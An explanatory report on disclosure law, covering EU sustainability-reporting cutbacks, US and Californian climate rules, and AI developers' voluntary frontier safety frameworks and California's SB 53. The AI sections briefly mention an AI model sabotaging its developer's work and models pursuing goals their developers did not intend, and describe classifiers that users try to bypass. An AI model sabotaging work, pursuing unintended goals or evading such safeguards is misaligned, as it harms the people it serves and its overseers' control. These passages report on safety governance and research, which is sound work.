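The Commission's impact assessment had predicted a cost of about €129,000 per company, and a 2022 study had predicted €151,000 to €179,000. These predictions were averages for about 48,000 companies, many of them smaller than any in the first wave, so the much higher actual costs don't show that the Commission's estimate was badly wrong.

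### How the EU cut the directive back

The political debate had turned to competitiveness before most companies published their first reports. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why the EU's economy was falling behind. He called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which later cut back the requirements, quotes this phrase as a reason for requiring fewer companies to report.

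On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a package that changes several laws at once. The EU has since used an omnibus to amend its AI Act too. One part of the 2025 package, soon known as "stop-the-clock", delayed reporting by the second and third waves of companies by two years. It passed almost unchanged and entered into force on 17 April, seven weeks after the proposal. By then, companies in the second wave were more than three months into the first year they had expected to report on.

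The delay did not help first-wave companies such as Norrby, which were due to lose some of their temporary exemptions. The Commission therefore adopted a "quick fix" in July 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation postponing ESRS disclosure requirements for wave one companies* (2025), the measure let these companies keep omitting certain disclosures for the 2025 and 2026 financial years. Companies with more than 750 employees also gained exemptions on subjects such as biodiversity and workers in the value chain, which had previously applied only to smaller companies.

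The permanent cuts took another year. The Commission had proposed to keep the requirement for companies with more than 1,000 employees and either €50 million in turnover or €25 million in assets. It estimated that this would remove about 80% of the companies covered and leave about 10,000. The European Parliament and the national governments went further. Under Directive 2026/470, which entered into force in March 2026, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover must report. Any company above these thresholds also meets the proposed ones, so the share removed must be higher than 80%.

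The Commission's proposal would still have required Norrby to report, but its €300 million turnover is too low for the final law to cover it. Its duty to report ends with the 2026 financial year. Its government may excuse it from reporting for 2025 and 2026, although by March 2026 many companies had probably finished most of the work on their 2025 reports.

The directive also protects suppliers from excessive questions. For example, a large appliance group that needs data about its value chain might send a 200-question questionnaire to a firm with 60 employees that makes its door seals. Under the new rules, the firm may refuse to answer anything that goes beyond a short voluntary standard, and the group has to tell it which questions those are. A contract can't take this right away. The group may fill the gaps with estimates.

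This protection applies only to suppliers with up to 1,000 employees, and only to questions asked for CSRD reporting. A customer can still ask for the same data to manage its own risks. Norrby, with 1,400 employees, doesn't have to report but also can't refuse its customers' CSRD questions under this protection.

### Shorter standards, with double materiality intact

EFRAG rewrote the standards for the companies still covered by the directive. Its December 2025 draft removed 61% of the mandatory datapoints and all of the voluntary ones. The European Commission adopted an amended version in July 2026, which entered into force on 10 November. Companies must use it from the 2027 financial year and may use it for 2026.

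EFRAG cut text more heavily than quantitative datapoints, which the draft reduced by only 30%, according to the analysis cited in EFRAG's study. Climate and a company's own workforce are among the three topics people search for most, and they were also among those cut most. The standards on these topics were long to begin with, so a fair amount may still remain.

Of the 22 changes the study covered, companies expected the largest savings from being relieved of estimating how sustainability risks would affect their future finances. Reducing the number of datapoints came fourth. Investors would probably like to have these estimates, and the TCFD had asked for something similar in its fourth disclosure. Companies may now leave out the figures if, for example, the effects are too uncertain to measure, as long as they describe the effects in words. The European Commission also gave them an extra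 year before they have to report on this at all.

Some of the Commission's other changes favour particular companies. Fund managers, for example, may leave out investments they manage for clients, on the grounds that other EU rules cover them. The Commission also tightened the rule on immaterial information. EFRAG's draft said that a company "is not required to" report it, but the final text generally forbids doing so. This should discourage companies from including such information just to satisfy a cautious auditor.

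The EU kept the duty to report, and that duty still covers more than financially material issues. If Norrby were large enough, it would still have to report the dead fish under Directive 2026/470. Companies' reports still need an independent check, but the directive drops the plan to make that check stricter later. It also drops the plan for separate standards for each industry, which could have made competitors' reports easier to compare.

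### The case for the cuts and the case against them

Draghi, the Commission and the legislators all argued that the reporting rules cost companies too much. The cost data support at least part of this argument. Prometeia found that costs rise by about 46% each time the number of employees doubles. A company with eight times as many employees as another would therefore pay only about three times as much, so the smaller company pays much more per employee. This is a good reason to exempt smaller companies, but the cost figures don't justify a specific cutoff, such as one that exempts a company with €300 million in turnover but not one with €500 million.

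The EU also argued that the cuts would help small suppliers. The study assumes that a reporting company has about 500 main suppliers, or 2,500 if it is large, so a few thousand reporting companies can send out a great many questionnaires. The European Parliament and Council say there is evidence that suppliers received disproportionate requests even though the CSRD already limited such requests. But this argument supports the right to refuse questions more than it supports the new thresholds, because a small supplier that can refuse gains less from a cut in the number of reporting companies.

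According to EFRAG's study, the shorter standards would save companies €3.7 billion from 2027 to 2031, or 34% of their reporting costs. This estimate is based on EFRAG's draft of the standards and the larger group of companies covered by the Commission's original proposal. The actual saving will be different, and probably smaller in euros because fewer companies have to report.

ESG Today's *Most Investors Concerned Simplified EU Sustainability Reporting Standards will Reduce Information Quality* reports that users of the data feared reports would be less comparable and would lose critical climate and environmental information. The same study concludes that any loss would be limited, because shorter reports are easier to use, and most users did not expect the new standards to affect how they assessed a company for financing. But it covered only about 50 users, and it examined only the standards,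 not what investors lose when a company like Norrby stops reporting altogether, which is probably the greater loss. A bank that lends to Norrby may then have to estimate the company's emissions or ask for the figures privately.

Frank Bold, a law organisation that works on corporate accountability, objected that the EU was weakening a law that had begun to work. Its review of the first reports of 100 large companies, *Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures*, argues that the CSRD had turned reporting into "a genuine management tool" for climate and social risks. More than half of the companies described transition plans, much as in EFRAG's larger sample. But one year of reports can't show how many of those plans existed before the CSRD.

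The cuts also disadvantaged companies that had prepared early. In the survey for EFRAG's study, 85% of companies in the later waves said they were fully or partly prepared, and many of them now won't have to report. For a first-wave company of Norrby's size, about €85,000 of the first year's cost was a one-off expense that it can't recover. If its government grants no exemption, Norrby will spend almost €700,000 on three reports before its duty ends. A second-wave competitor of the same size that ignored the directive from the start will have spent nothing. Managers who remember this have a reason to wait the next time the EU announces a reporting duty that will be phased in.

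The Commission must report by April 2031 on whether to bring more companies back under the directive. It has to weigh the need for data to guide private investment against the effect on competitiveness.

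## What became of climate disclosure law in the United States?

The US federal government abandoned its climate disclosure rule before any company had to comply with it, whereas the EU cut back a reporting law that companies were already following. The main climate reporting duties in the United States therefore now come from California.

### The federal rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets and decides what listed companies must tell investors. In March 2022 it proposed that they report their material climate risks and greenhouse gas emissions, and include certain climate-related figures in a note to their audited accounts. Many companies would have had to report Scope 3 emissions. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, asked the SEC at the time to reconsider how broad the Scope 3 requirement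 was, according to the office's *SEC's Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. Small suppliers had reason to worry, because their large customers would have needed data from them.

On 6 March 2024, after receiving more than 14,000 comments, the SEC voted three to two to adopt a weaker version of its proposed rule. The final version dropped Scope 3 emissions. It would have required only larger listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only if they judged those emissions material to investors.

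These concessions did not prevent lawsuits, which went to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. According to GRC Report's *Eighth Circuit Keeps SEC Climate Disclosure Rule on Hold Until Agency Acts*, industry groups and 25 states opposed the rule, while 18 states and the District of Columbia joined the case to support it. On 4 April 2024, less than a month after adopting the rule, the SEC suspended it until the court ruled.

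By 2025 Republicans who opposed the rule controlled the SEC. In March the commission voted to stop defending the rule in court, without repealing it. When the judges asked what it planned to do, the SEC replied in July that it did not intend to reconsider the rule and wanted the court to decide the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Shuns a Climate Reporting Rules Redo, Leaving Fate to Courts* (2025), the SEC would not say what it would do if the court upheld the rule. It probably preferred a court decision partly because a ruling that the SEC had exceeded its powers would spare it the work of a repeal and make it much harder for a later commission to adopt a similar rule.

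The court refused, and in September 2025 it put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal procedure or resumed defending it.

The SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule in May 2026. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), argues that the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority and would be bad policy in any case, because the costs outweigh the benefits to some investors and because companies should disclose what is material to their own business. Other securities rules already require companies to disclose material risks. Public pension managers disagreed, telling the SEC that the information isn't always available elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The TCFD's data give them some support, since companies around the world were far more likely to put climate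 disclosures in other reports than in their financial filings. The SEC could reply that much of that information was not material.

The repeal needs another vote by the commissioners. OneStop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (August 2026) reports that most lawyers expected a final decision in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates have questioned whether the reversal is legal, so the SEC may have to defend it in court. No court has yet decided whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule.

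An older federal programme is also at risk. Since 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency has required industrial facilities, now about 8,000, to report their emissions. Publishing those figures seems to have led the facilities to cut emissions. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end the requirement for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emission source and to suspend it until 2034 for the remaining one, oil and gas. It has not finalised the proposal, and facilities still had to report their 2025 emissions by 30 October 2026.

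### What California's two laws require

An emissions disclosure bill failed by a single vote in California's legislature in 2022, according to Maiden, Eddy and Schmoll in *Full value chain emission disclosures*. In October 2023, while the SEC's rule was still a proposal, Governor Newsom signed two disclosure laws, SB 253 on emissions and SB 261 on the financial risks that climate change poses to companies.

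| | SB 253 | SB 261 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California | US companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that do business in California, except insurers |
| What they must report | Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026, and Scope 3 from 2027 | Climate-related financial risks, and measures to reduce or adapt to them |
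| How often | Every year | Every two years, starting by 1 January 2026 |
| Where | To the state, which publishes the data | On the company's own website |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 a year | $50,000 a year |

The California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023), or SB 253, requires a covered company to report all its emissions under the GHG Protocol, whether or not they are material to its investors. It names consumers and local communities as well as investors among the people who should be able to use the data. Its penalty rules are more lenient for Scope 3 than for other emissions. The state would not penalise companies for Scope 3 errors made in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and until 2030 it could penalise them on Scope 3 only for failing to file.

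SB 261 takes nearly all of its content from existing disclosure frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 261* (2023) requires companies to follow the TCFD's 2017 recommendations "or any successor thereto", but also accepts a report based on the ISSB's standards. California therefore put the TCFD's eleven voluntary disclosures into state law instead of writing its own list. Legal Planet's *California issues the first state guidance for corporate climate risk disclosure* (2025) notes that a company could also have used its federal report if the SEC's rule had taken effect.

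California adopted the TCFD's vagueness along with its format. A company that can't make all the disclosures may disclose what it can, explain the gaps and describe how it will fill them. This resembles the UK's "comply or explain" rule. The state can penalise a company for an "inadequate or insufficient" report, but the law defines neither word.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is 0.05% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by SB 253, and 0.01% for the smallest covered by SB 261. A $50,000 fine could easily be less than the cost of preparing a serious climate-risk report, so compliance with SB 261 would have depended mostly on companies' wish to obey the law and protect their reputations.

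It isn't clear how many companies the laws cover. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution and climate regulator, estimated 2,596 for SB 253 and 4,160 for SB 261. ESG Dive reports that CARB relied on state business records and commercial data. CARB then published a preliminary list that included one company 13 times. The law firm Davis Polk found that without duplicates, the list contained 2,054 companies for SB 253 and 3,127 for SB 261.

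### Late rules and a lenient first year

SB 253 needed regulations from CARB to set the reporting date and fees, and CARB originally had until 1 January 2025 to adopt them. In 2024 Newsom proposed delaying both laws by two years, but the legislature did not accept this (Foley & Lardner, *California's Legislature Pushes Forward with Climate Accountability Bills*). It instead passed *Senate Bill No. 219* (2024), a smaller amendment that gave CARB six more months and let parent companies report for their subsidiaries. Companies still had to start reporting in 2026.

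CARB missed the new deadline too. In February 2026, its board approved a regulation that required the first Scope 1 and 2 reports by 10 August. In June, less than seven weeks before that date, CARB withdrew the regulation from legal review to make changes and announced that it would move the deadline to 10 November. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on 12 October. That left companies four weeks to report. CARB finished the regulation 21 months after the original deadline, a delay almost as long as the one Newsom had sought and the legislature had refused.

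The regulation covers only the first year of reporting. CARB is still writing the rules for 2027 onwards, so it has had to prepare companies for a permanent duty without being able to tell them exactly what they will have to do.

CARB had already eased the first year's requirements in December 2024, when it announced that companies could report whatever Scope 1 and 2 data they already had or were collecting. They could reuse a report written for another purpose, and they did not need an outside check. CARB also said it would not penalize incomplete reports if companies had made a good-faith effort, according to ISS-Corporate's *California SB 253 Update*.

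A company that had not been collecting data on 5 December 2024, the date of CARB's notice, did not have to report any emissions. In its *2026 SB253 Reporting Guidance* (2026), CARB asked these companies to send a letter saying so, and several had done so by September. The exemption was reasonable for companies that could not reconstruct a year of fuel and electricity use, but it meant that a company that had started measuring early had to publish its emissions while a competitor that had not could send a one-page letter. The EU's cuts had also left early preparers worse off than companies that waited.

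SB 261 did not get as far. In November 2025, six weeks before the first risk reports were due, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court blocked enforcement while it considered a challenge by business groups. CARB then made reporting voluntary. ESG Today's *California Sets August 2026 Deadline for First Corporate Climate Reports* says that 120 companies had submitted reports anyway by early 2026, less than 4% of the companies on CARB's list. The share that published a report may be higher, because some companies probably did so without sending it to CARB.

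On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand for now but found that its Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were likely unconstitutional. The remaining requirements are close to the emissions part of the SEC's 2024 rule, but they have no materiality test and also apply to private companies.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the next day. CARB has not published how many companies filed. The law gives CARB up to 90 days to put the reports online, so the public may have to wait until February 2027. Even then, the share of companies that complied will be hard to calculate, because CARB's list of covered companies is unreliable. A count that included the letters would also overstate how much emissions data California received.

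### How one state's law reaches the whole country

Suppose Tillman, a family-owned dishwasher maker in Ohio, has $1.2 billion in annual revenue. All its factories are in Ohio, and it makes 3% of its sales in California. The SEC's rule would not have applied to Tillman, because its shares don't trade on a stock exchange. SB 253 does apply, so Tillman must report the emissions from its Ohio factories.

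Three parts of the law produce this result. First, CARB takes its definition of "doing business in California" from the state's tax code. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a company can meet that definition through any transaction for financial gain in the state, or through sales there above a set amount. Tillman's $36 million of sales is enough. Second, the $1 billion threshold applies to worldwide revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations*, so it doesn't matter that most of Tillman's customers live elsewhere. Third, SB 253 counts emissions "regardless of location".

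The law covers only companies formed under US law. A European manufacturer that sells directly to Californians would not have to report, however large it was, but an American subsidiary with enough revenue of its own would.

Tillman could escape the law by giving up its Californian customers. Few large companies would do that, since California's economy would rank among the five largest in the world if it were a country. The chief litigation lawyer of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that led the court challenge, argues in ESG Today's *U.S. Court Pauses Implementation of California Climate Reporting Law* that one state should not be able to impose such a burden on the entire country. The objection has some force, because people in Ohio have no vote in California. But SB 253 doesn't limit what Tillman's factories may emit, and Congress could pass a national law.

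Without a federal rule, California's law matters much more. If the SEC's rule had taken effect, listed companies would have faced a national minimum, and California's law would mainly have extended reporting to private companies and required more detail. Now a large company with no foreign operations may have no general duty to publish its emissions except under California's law. Multinationals often have to report in the EU or in countries that use the ISSB's standards, so the loss of the federal rule affects them less.

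No other state has yet passed a law like California's. New York's Senate passed an emissions disclosure bill in February 2026 by 40 votes to 22, but it stalled in the Assembly. OneStop ESG reports that bills in New Jersey, Illinois and Colorado have also stalled. Colorado's draft exempted companies from any disclosure that would violate their right to free speech, which suggests its sponsors were watching the California case.

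SB 253's national reach therefore depends on one state's regulator and the courts that review its work. Because CARB was late, companies in every state got their instructions late, and one appeals ruling paused Scope 3 reporting for all of them. The AI safety laws depend somewhat less on a single state, because New York and Illinois have passed their own statutes.

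## What did AI developers promise in their voluntary safety frameworks, and did they keep to it?

The state AI laws build on documents that developers first wrote voluntarily. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping model weights secure. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments were often vaguely worded and that nobody was assigned to monitor what the companies did.

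In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. It consisted of if-then commitments, an idea that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced earlier that year. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what more capable models could do. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

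Anthropic (2026) later said that it had wanted the policy to make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, which might eventually inform the law.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

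Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The text of the promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, calls for companies to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

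The companies kept considerable discretion. They would choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and they could withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. They could also change their approach as the science developed, but they promised to announce and explain such changes.

### What the frameworks have in common

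By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. In an updated edition of its study, METR (2025) counted how many of the frameworks contained each of nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by the board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
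| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The element in the last row matters because a model can do badly on a test when the testers give it poor instructions or no tools. A company that tests this way may conclude that its model is below a threshold when a determined user could get much better performance from it.

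Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Only these six include conditions for halting both development and deployment, although all the signatories had accepted the Seoul wording on stopping. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has neither condition. METR counted only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as a detailed procedure, as in the TCFD's surveys.

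The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but companies define the thresholds differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model adds to the expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. If one company says its model has crossed its threshold and the other says its model hasn't, a reader can't tell whether the models differ or only the definitions do.

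### One threshold, from test to consequence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon of this kind that has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

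The policy doesn't specify a test score that determines whether the risk is high. For the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR describes trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. Newer models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, since a person who can answer questions about a pathogen may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

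Anthropic decided to treat relevant models as if they had crossed the threshold, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Under these safeguards, separate AI systems called classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Vetted users, such as some biologists, can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and has tightened security to make the model weights harder to steal.

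Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keeping these protections or better ones, whatever its competitors do. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough for the company to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

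The policy is much less definite about what happens if the safeguards stop working. Anthropic says it expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt. Anthropic doesn't say it would withdraw the model.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. In one small change in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the classifiers, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

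Anthropic's original policy required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The largest revision, version 3.0 in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Suppose Quill, the invented AI developer, has trained a model that crosses a threshold, and the required safeguards will take another four months to build. If Quill had copied the original policy, it would have to wait. Under a policy like version 3.4, it would have to delay only for extremely capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Even then, it would have to delay only if it had a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all competitors with such models had contained the risk. In any other case, it could publish a report that acknowledges the danger and explains why it is going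 ahead. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, and that US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of model security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

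Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, add another argument for the change, which is that a company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong incentive not to declare it. Their paper, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also points out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. In the first version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

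Many readers had understood the policy as a binding promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him explicitly, more than a dozen times, that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments from AI companies.

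Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they think dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They don't expect a worrying Risk Report to draw the public scrutiny that breaking an explicit promise would have drawn. They also note that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress. It must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. On balance, they still prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow, and they value the new reports because they also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

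Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place but gave up promises about more capable models, and some of these promises may have been close to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said the possibility was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one and turned the written case into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic was still examining the problem, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

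The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. METR's count of halting conditions is therefore probably out of date. But according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models used only inside the company.

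The Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes. Anthropic has kept a public changelog and published its reasons for version 3.0. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments across the industry had weakened without a clear justification. Without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

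### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published one by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. Two of the other five had published something related: IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for its on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

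Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and so owed a framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that the company still had none almost 16 months after the deadline.

The 12 companies that published frameworks had not necessarily kept all their promises. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet some part of the commitment.

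The TCFD period was similar in this respect. Thousands of organisations endorsed its recommendations, but only 4% of the companies in its last status report made all eleven disclosures. The Seoul signatories' failure is easier to establish because, unlike companies that endorsed the TCFD, they had promised to publish a particular document by a particular date.

### What the companies' scores measure

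Checking whether companies kept their promises is harder. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored an average of only 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 scored zero. The study measures how much of its good conduct a company can show to the public, so a zero doesn't show that a company had poor security. The 11 companies had not promised to publish details of their security and may have had good reasons to keep them secret, and some of them hardly develop models at all.

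Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the wording of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

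AI companies could close much of the gap without new science, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They might still reasonably object that aviation had decades to develop its practices. Vague wording also makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its promises. If Quill promises only to "consider" a pause, it can discuss one briefly, carry on and still have kept its promise.

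Anthropic has given one of the few detailed accounts of how well a company followed its own framework. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin. It considered the added risk minimal. A new version of the policy, published at the same time, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because three months had left too little time for careful testing. That explanation is plausible, but the change also shows how easily a company can alter a rule it has just broken. Anthropic now commissions a third-party review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

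Two indices cover companies' conduct more broadly. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, four received a lower grade this time and one a higher grade.

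These grades are partly a matter of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades.

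The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness more than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, many of them about training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. But all six companies for which the index reports a change scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), and some companies had stopped publishing facts that they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, even though it never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company has said when it would stop developing a model.

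AI developers had no single official template like the TCFD's eleven disclosures. The Seoul text listed topics but let each company choose the format and level of detail, so researchers had to write their own checklists to compare the frameworks. The results depend heavily on the checklist. Anthropic's policy contained all nine of METR's elements, which METR took from what companies had already written, but the company scored 34% on SaferAI's 65 criteria.

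## What do SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it turn from a promise into a duty?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. One reason the legislature gave, in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), was that not all major developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, even though they had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice.

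### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also written SB 253, the emissions disclosure law, and SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 was closer to a performance standard than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down completely.

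In his veto statement, Newsom called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that request led to the working group behind the June 2025 California report. Bommasani and colleagues drew on experiments, simulations and historical cases, including the fossil-fuel industry. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists projected global warming about as accurately as independent researchers did, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

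The Exxon case supports both halves of the report's motto, "trust but verify". A company often has the best evidence about the risks of its own product, so it makes sense to rely on its expertise, but it may withhold that evidence if publishing it would hurt sales. The problem could be worse in AI because outsiders can't test a model that a developer hasn't released or shared with them, whereas climate scientists outside Exxon could measure carbon dioxide and temperatures themselves.

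SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. In July Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency requirements. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents them as applying the report's advice. A California State Assembly analysis called the expanded bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

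SB 53 was weakened before Newsom signed it in September 2025. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the legislature, starting by January 2027. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom's verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

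### Who has to comply, and for which risks

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

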